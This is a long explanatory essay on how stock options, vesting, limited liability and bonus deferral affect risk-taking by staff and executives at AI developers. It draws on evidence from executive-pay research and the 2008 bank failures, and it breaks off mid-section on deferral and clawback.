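# How pay, job security and competition for talent affect risk-taking inside AI developers

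## How a contract can change the risks a person takes

Staff at AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide which models to train, how long to test them, when to release them and what to report when something goes wrong. Many of these people hold stock in their employer worth far more than their yearly salary, and their contracts determine what happens to that stock if a decision turns out well or badly, or if they leave. Economists have studied contracts like these since the 1970s, mostly in banks and listed companies. Nobody seems to have measured how they affect safety decisions inside an AI developer, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields.

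In this theory, a principal sets a contract meant to guide the choices of an agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, described this relationship as any arrangement in which one party engages another to act on its behalf and delegates some decisions. If both parties pursue their own interests, they argued, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal, and reducing this conflict costs money. The principal pays to monitor the agent, the agent may pay to prove good faith (with an outside audit, for example), and some loss still remains.

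Their principals were stockholders and lenders, and their agent was a manager. A large company has more layers. Usually stockholders elect directors, directors appoint executives and executives hire researchers, so most people in the middle are an agent to one party and a principal to another. People outside the company would suffer if a model did serious harm, but they are not principals, because they neither set the terms of these contracts nor sign them.

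Researchers make the earliest risky decisions when they choose which training runs to attempt and which strange results to pursue. Later, employees who work as risk evaluators judge whether a model is safe enough to train or release, executives decide, and directors oversee the executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group also assesses the risk that remains after the safeguards and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

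Risk evaluators advise on a release but don't approve it, and they may hold the same kind of financial stake as the person who does. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity when it advertised for a head of preparedness, whose work feeds into release decisions.

### What the pay consists of

Equity means pay in company stock, or in rights whose value depends on the stock. A restricted stock unit is a company's promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met, usually that the employee still works there on a given date. The unit is then worth the same as the share, whether that is $100 or $20. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, and it pays only if the share is worth more than that. If the exercise price is $100, the holder makes $50 on a share worth $150 and nothing on a share worth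 $100 or less.

Employees come to own these grants gradually, on a vesting schedule that often begins with a cliff, a minimum period before any of the equity becomes theirs. If 4,800 units vest monthly over four years with a one-year cliff, someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, while someone who leaves after twelve keeps 1,200 units. Each further month adds 100. Employees may still be unable to turn vested shares into cash, because a private company's shares have no public market. Some private companies therefore occasionally hold a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff can sell some of their stock. Vesting gives employees a reason to stay and to care about the share price while they wait, but once they sell shares in a tender offer, later changes in the price don't affect what they earned from those shares.

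Economists call pay convex when it rises with good results more than it falls with bad ones. The standard example is a stock option. If an option lets its holder buy a share at $100, the current price, a $50 rise in the share price lets the holder gain $50 by exercising it. A $50 fall takes away no exercise value, because the option had none at $100. A restricted stock unit gains or loses $50 with the same changes, so it is not convex over that range. But a share price cannot fall below zero, so if a decision does more damage than the company is worth, the unit's value does not reflect the excess.

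### Risks a company wants, and risks it puts on others

A company can have good reasons to offer convex pay. Research risk is the chance that a project fails, at a cost to the company or the researcher, and stockholders often want more of it. Someone who owns a small piece of a hundred companies can accept one failed training run if the successes make up for it. The researcher who proposed the run has one job and one employer, and may prefer a dull, safe project. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, by Ingolf Dittmann, Ko-Chia Yu and Dan Zhang in the Review of Finance, argues in its summary that chief executives take too little risk without sufficient incentives. The summary also offers a reason why boards use options. Many people feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, and an option protects them from part of the loss.

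The risk of harm to others is the chance that a decision injures people outside the company, who have no part in the contract. A failed training run might waste $200 million of the stockholders' money, whereas a released model that helps someone disable a power grid does most of its damage to people who own no stock. This makes the contract hard to write, because both kinds of risk-taking are rewarded through the same share price. A researcher who tries an unproven design holds the same options, on the same terms, as an executive who cuts a month of testing.

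### Limited liability and risk-shifting

Stockholders have limited liability, which means they can lose the value of their stock, but the company's creditors and the people it harms cannot take their houses. Jensen and Meckling imagined an entrepreneur with $10,000 in a company that wants to borrow $100 million. If a very risky investment succeeds, the entrepreneur keeps most of the gain, but if it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting, and Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker on borrowed money with one's own losses capped at a small stake.

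They also pointed out that stock in an indebted company is a kind of option. The stockholders can buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or they can default and leave it to the lenders. Like any option, the stock gains value when the range of possible outcomes widens, and that gain comes at the lenders' expense.

Debt can make a gamble better for a company's owner even when it lowers the company's average return. In a hypothetical example, a company owes $80 million and can choose either a safe project that returns $100 million or a gamble with even odds of returning $150 million or $20 million. The gamble returns $85 million on average, $15 million less than the safe project. After the debt is repaid, the safe project leaves the owner $20 million. The gamble leaves the owner $70 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $35 million, which is $15 million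 more than the safe project. The lenders bear the loss, because their average repayment falls from $80 million to $50 million.

The rest of Jensen and Meckling's argument depends on the fact that lenders can anticipate an owner shifting risk onto them. They lend less for the same promised repayment or write conditions into the loan, and the owner bears the cost in both cases. The owner will therefore want to promise restraint if there is a cheap way to do so. Members of the public can't protect themselves this way, because they never agreed to a price and cannot refuse to deal. An owner who shifts risk onto them pays for it only if a court, a regulator or a customer forces the owner to.

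A court, though, can only collect what the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, begins with a person who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. For that person the accident costs $30,000, exactly as a much smaller accident would. In his model a party spends x on care, the chance of an accident p(x) falls as care rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for everybody together is the one that minimises

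x + p(x)h.

Suppose a risk-neutral party must pay for any harm it causes, but its assets y are smaller than the harm h. It can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y, the cost of care plus its expected payment, rather than x + p(x)h. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

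He found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a party that took proper care owes nothing. Because taking proper care removes the whole liability, it can be worthwhile even for a party that could never pay the full damages. The rule requires a court to determine what proper care was, which may be the hardest part with a new technology.

Whether AI developers could pay for the harm they cause depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether they could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could and several start-ups could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors had stayed confident. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concluded that other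 pressures, including the race for market share, matter more. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, considered larger losses, such as the $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina and the $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. He thinks no AI company could pay for damage on that scale. The two authors disagree less than they seem to, because growing richer gives a company more reason to prevent a $20 billion accident, but its whole value would still cover only a small part of a $16 trillion one.

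### A release with numbers

Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its executives are deciding whether to release a model. If the release goes well, the company's value rises by 20%, or $100 billion. If it goes badly, the stock falls to zero and people outside the company lose $3 trillion. The chance of the bad outcome is p, and for now we consider only money.

For each dollar of stock, a stockholder gains 20 cents with probability 1 − p and loses the whole dollar with probability p. On average the release pays if

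0.2(1 − p) − p > 0, so p < 0.2/1.2 = 16.7%.

Now count everyone's losses. The gain is still $100 billion, but the loss is $500 billion plus $3,000 billion:

100(1 − p) − 3,500p > 0, so p < 100/3,600 = 2.8%.

(This treats the company's gain as the whole benefit to the world. If customers gain too, the limit is somewhat higher.)

Releases whose risk falls between the two limits are good for stockholders but bad for everyone taken together. At a 10% chance of disaster, stockholders gain $40 billion on average and outsiders lose $300 billion. Stockholders would also turn down some precautions that are worthwhile overall. A safeguard that costs $6 billion and cuts the chance of disaster by half a percentage point is worth $18 billion to everyone taken together but only $3 billion to stockholders.

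An executive who approves the release at 10% is serving the stockholders faithfully, because limited liability protects them from most of the damage. A contract that tied the executive's interests more closely to theirs would therefore not change the decision.

An option whose exercise price equals today's share price gives its holder 20 cents for each dollar of stock it covers after a success, and nothing after a disaster. Exercising the option today would also yield nothing, so a disaster leaves the holder no worse off than exercising it now. If p is the probability of disaster, the average gain is 0.2(1 − p), which is positive unless disaster is certain.

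That calculation ignores the option's remaining time value. The share might still rise later for some other reason, and a disaster would destroy that chance too. The correction can be large. For a ten-year option on a $100 share whose price swings by 50% a year, with interest rates at zero, the standard Black-Scholes formula gives a value of about $57 before the release and $73 after a success. On those values the limit is 22%, so a new ten-year option encourages only slightly more risk-taking than stock. The danger is greater near expiry, when little time value is left to lose.

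| Whose money | Gain if it goes well | Loss if it goes badly | Loss per $1 of gain | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $100 billion | $3,500 billion | $35 | 2.8% |
| Stockholder, per $100 of stock | $20 | $100 | $5 | 16.7% |
| Holder of a ten-year option on a $100 share | $16 | $57 | $3.60 | 22% |
| Holder of the same option at expiry | $20 | $0 | $0 | no limit |

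### Why convex pay need not make people bold

The table treats people as if they cared only about averages. Most people are risk-averse, which means they would take a sure sum over a gamble with the same average. In *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, Stephen Ross (2004) proved that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse person more willing to gamble. He used this result to challenge the common belief that options make their holders bolder.

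Suppose an agent receives f(x) when the company is worth x, and let A(w) measure how averse the agent is to risk when their wealth is w. Then the agent's aversion to swings in the company's value is

A(f(x)) · f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x).

The last term is the effect people usually have in mind. When pay is convex, f″ is positive and the agent becomes less averse to risk. The first term can cancel this effect. When pay is steep, f′ is large, so each swing in the company's value causes a larger swing in the agent's own wealth. The contract also changes the agent's level of wealth, f(x), which may make them more or less averse to risk.

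Convex pay, such as stock options, can make an employee less willing to take a risk. Suppose two employees each have $200,000 in savings and equity worth $2 million. One holds stock, and the other holds options, about to expire, on $10 million of stock with a total exercise price of $8 million. A project has even odds of raising the share price by 30% or cutting it by 20%. The stockholder would end up with $2.8 million or $1.8 million, and the option holder with $5.2 million or $200,000. Suppose also that both judge gains and losses in proportion to their wealth, so that halving it is as bad as doubling it is good. The project is then worth as much to the stockholder as a sure $2.24 million, slightly more than the $2.2 million each employee already has. It is worth only a sure $1.02 million to the option holder, who would refuse it even though their average outcome is higher than the stockholder's.

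So the effect of options on risk-taking depends heavily on how much the holder already stands to lose. Options can make people cautious when the share price is far above the exercise price, but leave them little to protect when it is at or below it. To see which effect is stronger in practice, economists have studied what executives did when their option grants changed.

### Salary, reputation, conscience and fear

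An employee could also lose more than stock in a disaster. They would lose their salary, and the employer's name would look bad on their résumé, although people with a strong outside option (the best alternative they have if they leave) may hardly feel either loss. Employees may also have to live with having hurt people, or might be killed themselves. Trout criticizes the standard model of companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause because it leaves out future profits and everything that is not money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident.

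Put a money value K on all these costs together, for an employee with stock worth W. The release now pays if

p < 0.2W/(1.2W + K).

To lower the limit to 2.8%, the level found when everyone's losses are counted, K has to be six times W, which is $6 million for someone with $1 million of stock and $600 million for someone with $100 million. If K stays at $6 million while the stock grows, the limit rises from 2.8% at $1 million to 11.1% at $10 million and 15.9% at $100 million. As an employee's stock grows larger than everything else they could lose, they come to judge risks much as an outside investor would.

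K can vary. Rich people will usually pay more to stay alive, and some people would refuse the risk at any price. Selling shares in a tender offer reduces W, which by this formula makes the seller more careful. But a person with savings can also better afford to lose what is left.

Fear for one's own life looks like the most promising of these restraints because many people in the field say they are afraid, but K includes only the part of the danger that a person's own decision changes. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, and reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts it between 10% and 25%. Those estimates cover the danger from AI as a whole, so they don't measure K. Somebody who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month would be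 barely safer for refusing, and would still give up the gain, so they can be sincerely frightened and carry on. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he stopped dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots after concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not."

### Four tests for a comparison

Banks, research funders and software companies have tried many ways of paying people who take risks. How much their experience applies to AI developers depends on the answers to four questions.

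A bad loan hurts the bank that made it, so bank stock gives its holders some reason to avoid bad loans. In the release example, however, the stockholders bear only one-seventh of the total loss. Evidence that stock makes managers careful with their own company's money is therefore weak evidence that it makes them careful about harm to people outside it.

Withholding or recovering pay works best when the harm appears before the pay is released. Companies can defer a bonus, paying it years after the work with the right to cancel it in between, or claw back pay they have already handed over. Deferral does nothing if the harm appears after the last payment, and a clawback is hard to enforce once the money is gone. Trout quotes John Downer, who writes on catastrophic technologies, as saying that this is a problem for rare accidents in general because managers hold their posts for only a few years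 at a time. The people responsible for a model may still have unvested stock to lose if a flaw surfaces within a year, but they may have sold everything by the time someone misuses a copy of the model five years later.

If no one can measure the harm, or the risk of it, rewards for duties that are easy to count will draw effort away from safety, which economists call the multitasking problem. A clean record is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A developer with a 2.8% chance of disaster at each release would complete ten releases without one about 75% of the time. A developer with a 16.7% chance at each release would still have the same clean record about 16% of the time.

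No employee can repay $3 trillion, but a contract can still set the right limit on risk if the employee stands to lose $35 for every dollar they stand to gain, the ratio in the first row of the table. For example, an employee who would earn a bonus of about $286,000 for a successful release, but lose $10 million in deferred pay after a disaster, would accept at most a 2.8% chance of disaster, which is the right limit. This works only if the employee turns down any rival offering stock with the full 20% gain attached, and is not already so rich that losing $10 million would make no difference.

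## Executive stock options: what happened when grants changed

Companies that pay their executives heavily in stock options tend to have more volatile share prices. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) cites more than a dozen studies that found this pattern, the earliest from 1987. Options may make executives bolder, but the causation could also run the other way. A board that already has risky projects to pursue may grant options because it fears that a cautious chief executive would otherwise turn those projects down.

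To tell the two apart, economists look for changes in option grants that were unrelated to how much risk a company wanted, or for sudden dangers that no board could have planned for. They have studied several of each, with mixed results.

### Delta and vega

Researchers describe an executive's holdings with two numbers. Delta is the amount the executive gains when the share price rises by 1%. Vega is the amount the executive gains when the share price's volatility rises by one percentage point, for example when its typical yearly swing grows from 50% to 51%. The table gives both for a $100 share and for two ten-year options on it, using the same assumptions as for the ten-year option in the release example.

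| Holding | Value | Delta | Vega |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $100 | $1.00 | $0 |
| New option, exercise price $100 | $57 | $0.79 | $0.92 |
| Old option, exercise price $10 | $91 | $0.99 | $0.10 |

The new option's payoff is convex, so its value rises sharply when the stock becomes more volatile (it has a large vega). The old option behaves much more like a share. Someone who joined a start-up when its stock was cheap may hold options like the old one.

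When a board replaces $57 of stock with one new option, the holder's delta rises from 57 cents to 79 cents and vega rises from zero to 92 cents. As in Ross's formula, the higher vega gives the holder a reason to want more volatility, while the higher delta gives a reason to want less.

*How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) says that most earlier research tried to hold delta constant and measure the effect of vega alone. In theory, extra vega with the same delta can only encourage risk-taking. But boards choose how many options to grant, which changes both delta and vega, and theory doesn't settle whether granting more options increases or reduces risk-taking.

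### Grants that grew on a schedule

Shue and Townsend's study relies on the fact that American boards often fix an executive's option grants for several years at a time, most commonly two. On a fixed-value plan, the chief executive receives options worth the same amount every year until the plan ends, and then the amount usually jumps. The two economists used pay records for chief executives of large and mid-sized American companies from 1992 to 2010, and predicted each executive's next jump from the length of their last plan. If someone's plans had started in 1990 and 1992, they predicted a new one in 1994, regardless of what was happening at the company that year.

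New grants grew by about 15% more in the predicted years than in other years. Shue and Townsend estimated from 3,692 yearly observations that a 10% larger grant raises the volatility of the company's shares by 3.8%. At the median company, volatility would rise from 29% a year to about 30%.

Shue and Townsend then compared fixed-number plans with fixed-value plans. An executive on a fixed-number plan gets the same number of options every year, so a rising share price makes each new grant more valuable. Suppose two executives each receive 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the share price then rises by 20%. The executive on a fixed-number plan gets another 28,128 options, now worth $1.2 million, while the one on a fixed-value plan gets 23,440 options worth $1 million. Shue and Townsend looked at price rises shared by a whole industry, which no single executive controls. They found that volatility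 then grew more at companies with fixed-number plans, by between 2.8% and 4.2% for every 10% of extra option value.

Gormley and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the study, objected that the method works only if boards choose these plans without considering the effect on risk. The published checks address part of this objection. Volatility did not rise significantly in the predicted years when option pay failed to grow, and the two groups of companies responded similarly to industry price rises in years when neither kind of plan was in effect. The finding is also more credible because two methods with quite different weaknesses produced similar results.

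The kind of risk the executives took matters more for AI developers than the exact percentage. Nearly half of the added volatility came from borrowing, and Shue and Townsend found no clear change in investment. Borrowing can make a company's shares more volatile even if it keeps making the same products in the same way. If a company has $100 million in assets and no debt, a $10 million loss costs its stockholders 10%. If it first borrows $50 million and pays that money out to them, the same loss costs them 20% of their remaining $50 million in stock.

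The effect was three to five times larger when the new options were a large share of an executive's total options than when they were a small share. This fits Ross's argument that people with a lot already at stake respond less. The effect also looked about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The study measured modest increases, mostly of 10% to 15%. The paper warns that very large grants to people with little other wealth could reduce risk-taking, so these percentages shouldn't be scaled up to the fortunes some AI staff hold.

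### A sudden danger

Gormley and colleagues instead started with a sudden change in risk. The National Toxicology Program, a US government body, publishes a list of substances that cause cancer. When it adds a chemical, companies whose employees have worked with it face lawsuits and new regulation over past exposure. Earlier work by two of them put the typical potential liability at around 5% of a company's assets.

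The team compared 143 companies with 341 companies in related industries. The 143 were in industries where a federal survey had found that at least 5% of workers handled a newly listed chemical. The survey did not identify individual companies, so some of the 143 may never have used the chemical, which would make the measured effects too small. Chemicals were added to the list in 1985, 1989, 1991, 2000 and 2004.

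Boards reacted almost immediately. In the three years after a listing, they cut the delta of the chief executive's yearly pay by about $12,900 and its vega by about $7,600, compared with the other companies. So risk affects option grants, as critics of the older studies had suspected. Because the rise in risk led to less option pay here, a simple comparison of options and volatility could have hidden any effect the options had.

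But chief executives still held the stock and options they had received earlier, when nobody expected the listing. Gormley and colleagues could therefore test whether executives with more vega responded differently to the same bad news. The variance of returns, which is volatility squared, rose by about 0.10 at the average affected company, from a typical level of 0.23. The increase was 0.05 larger where the executive's vega was one standard deviation higher.

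Executives with more vega did less to reduce risk for stockholders. They built up less cash, made smaller cuts to research and were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a business in another field, a common way to spread risk. Executives with more delta cut debt further and saved more cash, as the theory predicts. The findings on cash, research and acquisitions are statistically firmer than those on debt and overall volatility. The evidence also doesn't fully rule out that bolder people had taken the jobs that came with more options.

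These results don't measure whether the companies protected their workers. Paying down debt helps a company survive a lawsuit without helping the person who inhaled the chemical. Some of the caution may not have helped stockholders either, since share prices tended to fall when affected companies announced acquisitions in other fields. Executives with less vega were more careful about the company's survival, and perhaps about their own jobs, but the study doesn't show whether they were more careful about harm to anyone else.

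### When options became costly to report

Until 2005, American companies could usually report a new stock option as costing nothing, provided its exercise price equalled the share price on the day of the grant. An accounting rule called FAS 123R then required them to report its estimated value as an expense. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, found that the share of chief executives' pay that came from options then fell by about 17 percentage points, with the largest drops at the companies that would have had the largest new expense to report. Boards made up much of the difference with restricted stock, bonuses and long-term awards, so vega dropped while delta changed little.

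If vega encourages risk-taking, these companies should have become more cautious. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence of this in the companies' investment, financing or overall risk. An offsetting change in delta doesn't easily explain the result, because delta had hardly moved.

Vega may have fallen less than measured. Many boards switched to performance shares, which executives receive only if the company reaches a target. Like an option, such a share has a convex payoff: it pays nothing below the target and increasing amounts above it. Shue and Townsend cite research showing that nearly 40% of equity awards had performance conditions by 2008, and the standard pay database lacks the detail needed to calculate their vega.

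Older options could also have delayed any effect of the rule. The carcinogen study found that chief executives' older holdings still supplied almost half of their vega three years after a listing, even though boards had changed new grants straight away. An executive with many old options in 2006 had little reason to become more cautious just because that year's grant came in shares. Gormley and colleagues also point out that more than a hundred companies had begun reporting the expense voluntarily as early as 2002, and that the rule reached all the others at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. If volatility was rising across the market for other reasons, that rise could have hidden a fall caused by the rule.

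Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang reached the opposite conclusion in a later study of the same rule, *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*. They compared how risk changed at companies the rule affected and at other companies, and found that the affected ones cut both market-wide and company-specific risk, for a total decline of 8%. Hayes and colleagues mention a fourth natural experiment, studied by Angie Low (2009). After a court ruling made hostile takeovers less likely, volatility fell at companies whose managers had little vega.

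On balance, the evidence suggests that options make executives more willing to take risks with their company's money, but the effects are modest. The 2012 result is a good reason not to expect much from replacing one kind of equity with another while executives keep the equity they already have.

### Options for ordinary staff

A chief executive can move the share price with a decision such as borrowing a billion dollars, but most employees cannot noticeably affect it, which creates a free-rider problem. Suppose 5,000 employees own equal parts of 10% of a company. An employee whose extra work adds $1 million to the company's value gains $20, and would gain almost as much by leaving the extra work to the other 4,999.

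Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that companies innovate more when they grant options to people below the executive level, although this reasoning implies that such options should hardly affect what staff do. The effect was larger where free-riding was weaker, where most employees received options and where the options took longer to expire. It came mainly from the incentive to take risks rather than the incentive to perform well. Shi, Xiao and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about the risk-taking incentive using data from Chinese companies, but found that options worked better when companies limited the range of recipients.

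This is a little puzzling, because one employee's choices have as little effect on the volatility of the shares as on their price. Perhaps options affect how groups behave. A team whose members all hold options may be more patient with a colleague's failed experiment, since everyone gains if the next one succeeds and nobody's options lose much if it fails. Ordinary shares don't offer the same protection against losses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Options NOT ownership equal innovation* (2016), an article about Chang's research, suggests that share ownership might even reduce innovation.

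At AI developers, free-riding is probably weak among a few people and strong among the rest. At a company worth $500 billion, a senior researcher with $50 million of stock owns 0.01%, and gains $500,000 if their new training method adds 1% to the company's value. A tester with $1 million of stock who spends a month finding a flaw that would have cost the company $100 million preserves only $200 of their stock's value. If the flaw would have hurt only outsiders and cost the company nothing, the tester's stock gives them no reason to look for it.

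In *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues found that giving options to ordinary staff leads to fewer work-related injuries, and they used the 2005 accounting rule to check that the options were the cause. They think options help because employees stay longer and cooperate more. The effect was larger in companies where employees had more scope to free-ride, which suggests that options can partly overcome free-riding. But factory workers can see a colleague being careless and may get hurt if they ignore it. Someone who trains an AI model will usually never meet the people it harms, so this result gives only weak support for using options to protect them.

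### What share prices miss

The carcinogen study also shows how poorly volatility measures harm to other people. The survey that found workers handling these chemicals ended in 1983, and the last additions to the list came in 2004. Before each listing, the affected companies' share prices were about as volatile as those of the comparison group, although their employees had already been working with something that causes cancer. Volatility diverged only when the chemical was listed and stockholders could expect to pay for the harm.

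Executives with vested equity could also sell it before any lawsuit was settled. In the year of a listing, chief executives of affected companies exercised about $2 million more in options than those at other companies, and in the following year about $1 million more, though some may have kept the shares they bought. AI staff with vested equity and a buyer for it could likewise sell when a flaw in a model comes to light.

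These studies mostly recorded debt, cash and acquisitions, rather than research risk or the risk of harm to others. Their findings on research spending are the most relevant to AI developers. Executives with more vega protected that spending better when trouble came, so a board that wants its researchers to keep attempting uncertain projects has some reason to pay its chief executive in options.

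The contracts set no large penalty for harming anyone, let alone the $35 of loss per dollar of gain required in the release example. Economists can compare how executives behave when paid in options and when paid in shares, but that comparison cannot show how they would behave if they had that much to lose.

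## Bank bonuses before and after the 2008 crisis

Some bank executives lost most of the wealth they held in their own banks' stock in the 2008 crisis. According to *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010), when share prices peaked in early 2007, James Cayne, then chief executive of Bear Stearns, held stock in his bank worth $963 million, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held about $931 million. Cayne got $61 million for his shares in March 2008, when JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns in an emergency sale. Fuld's shares became worthless that September, when Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

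Several commentators concluded that pay could not have caused the risk-taking, because nobody would knowingly lose $900 million. They argued that the executives must have misjudged the danger. If they were right, changing the contracts of people who take large risks will do little to reduce those risks, at banks or at AI developers. Regulators in Britain and the European Union still changed bankers' contracts.

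### What the executives had already taken out

Bebchuk and colleagues thought the commentators had looked at only part of the money. Using company filings, they added up what the top five executives at each bank collected from bonuses and stock sales between 2000 and 2008, leaving out salaries. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars, at January 2009 prices.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
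|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 | $164 |
| Stock sales, after the cost of buying shares | $1,106 | $850 |
| Stock left after the collapse | $29 | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 | $1,014 |
| Value of their holdings in 2000 | $798 | $601 |
| Difference | $664 | $413 |

Both teams came out well ahead, while anyone who held the stock from 2000 lost most of their investment. The two chief executives' gains differed, however. Fuld took out $523 million, against initial holdings of about $301 million. Cayne kept more of his stock to the end and finished only about $28 million ahead.

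Neither Bear Stearns nor Lehman clawed back any bonuses, even though the record profits behind them had turned into losses. Executives generally couldn't sell their stock awards for five years, but they had been at the banks so long that an older award became sellable every year. Between 2000 and 2007, each bank's executive team sold more shares than it still held at the collapse: 8.1 million compared with 6.8 million at Bear Stearns, and 23.5 million compared with 18.8 million at Lehman.

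Large payouts don't by themselves prove an incentive to gamble. The money Fuld collected in 2001 was safe whatever he did in 2005, so his incentive in 2005 depended on how much stock he expected to sell before a failure came to light. In the release example, a stockholder accepts up to a 16.7% chance of disaster. If they can sell half their stock at the higher price before the disaster, they still gain $20 per $100 of stock when all goes well. In a disaster they lose only $40, because the $10 gain on the half they sold offsets part of the $50 loss on the half they kept. They would then accept up to a 33% chance of disaster.

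Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't see the collapse coming, since the executives kept stock they could have sold in 2007. An executive who sees no danger will behave the same way under any contract. Bebchuk and colleagues also say they have not shown that pay changed any decision.

### Banks whose chief executives held more stock

If badly aligned pay caused the crisis, banks whose chief executives had more of their own money in their bank's stock should have lost less. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on 95 large American banks by comparing each chief executive's holdings at the end of 2006 with the bank's stock return from July 2007 to December 2008.

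Banks whose chief executives had a higher delta did worse. A delta one standard deviation higher, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity (profit as a share of stockholders' capital) 10.5 points lower. Vega and the ratio of cash bonus to salary were not reliably related to performance once Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for each bank's size, valuation and earlier returns. Neither was the percentage of the bank that its chief executive owned, so the result depends somewhat on how one measures the chief executive's stake.

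The chief executives themselves lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what those shares had been worth. The median loss was $5.1 million, about two years' pay for the median chief executive. More than three-quarters of them reported selling no shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no trades that would have protected them against a fall in the share price.

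This finding is compatible with the Bear Stearns and Lehman figures because the two studies cover different years. Bebchuk and colleagues counted share sales from 2000 onwards, when the banks were still doing well. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at sales in 2007 and 2008, when the banks already held the loans and securities that ruined them. Executives may have sold shares steadily for years, as people with most of their wealth in one company tend to do, and still not have foreseen the crash.

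The comparison between banks also has limits. It can't show the effect of a practice that nearly all of them shared, such as basing yearly bonuses on yearly profits. It finds only a correlation, which could arise because bolder people choose to hold more of their bank's stock. It also measures only stockholders' losses, not the harm to taxpayers and people who lost jobs in the recession.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with large stakes took risks that looked good for stockholders at the time. If so, their pay was working as intended. But bank stockholders could expect a government rescue to cover part of the losses in a disaster, so a risk could benefit them while harming the country. This is the risk-shifting that Jensen and Meckling described, with taxpayers bearing part of the lenders' loss. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that bankers took too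 much risk because they held too little stock, but much weaker evidence that their pay was harmless. It should worry AI developers that rely on large stock grants to keep their staff careful.

### Paying loan officers by volume or by results

Unlike those two studies, *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) shows pay changing people's decisions, in an experiment in India. The researchers recruited loan officers from commercial banks to judge real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session, an officer judged six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the lender had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned the officer a pay scheme for each session. Their main comparisons cover 206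 officers and 14,369 decisions.

Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining a loan. A second scheme paid a commission on every approved loan. A third had higher stakes, with a reward for good loans and a penalty for bad ones. Officers earned about one and a half times their normal hourly wage, which was roughly $2.50.

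Compared with the basic scheme, commissions reduced the lender's profit per loan by up to 5% of the size of a typical loan, or about $320. The high-stakes scheme raised it by up to 3.5%, or about $220, and made officers only slightly less willing to lend. Officers on commission still didn't approve every loan, and Cole and colleagues think this was because they cared about their careers or reputations.

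The officers also gave each application a risk rating. The researchers told them that the ratings had no effect on their pay and that nobody supervising the sessions would review the ratings. Officers on commission still inflated them by up to 0.3 standard deviations, whether the loan was good or bad. A bank that looked only at these ratings could have believed that the loans approved on commission were safer. An AI developer that rewards staff for releasing models could get more optimistic risk assessments for the same reason, even if nobody intends to mislead.

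In some sessions, Cole and colleagues paid the officers three months late. Officers then put 5% to 14% less effort into screening (measured by how much of each file they read and how much they spent on extra information), and the quality of the loans they approved fell a little. The delay also reduced the harm done by commissions, because it weakened bad incentives as well as good ones.

Other sessions imitated a clawback by giving officers 200 rupees (about $4.50) at the start, which they could lose by approving bad loans. Officers screened harder and lent more cautiously, but the lender's profits changed only moderately.

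The researchers already knew how every loan had turned out, so the three-month delay revealed nothing new. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of deferral but not its main benefit, which is time to see how loans perform. In real lending, waiting a few months would reveal a great deal about this, since more than 90% of the defaults in these files happened within five months.

### How deferral and clawback work

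Suppose a banker earns a $1 million bonus for a decision that has a 5% chance of hidden failure, and that half of such failures surface within three years and three-quarters within six. If the bank pays the bonus at once and never reclaims it, a failure costs the banker nothing.

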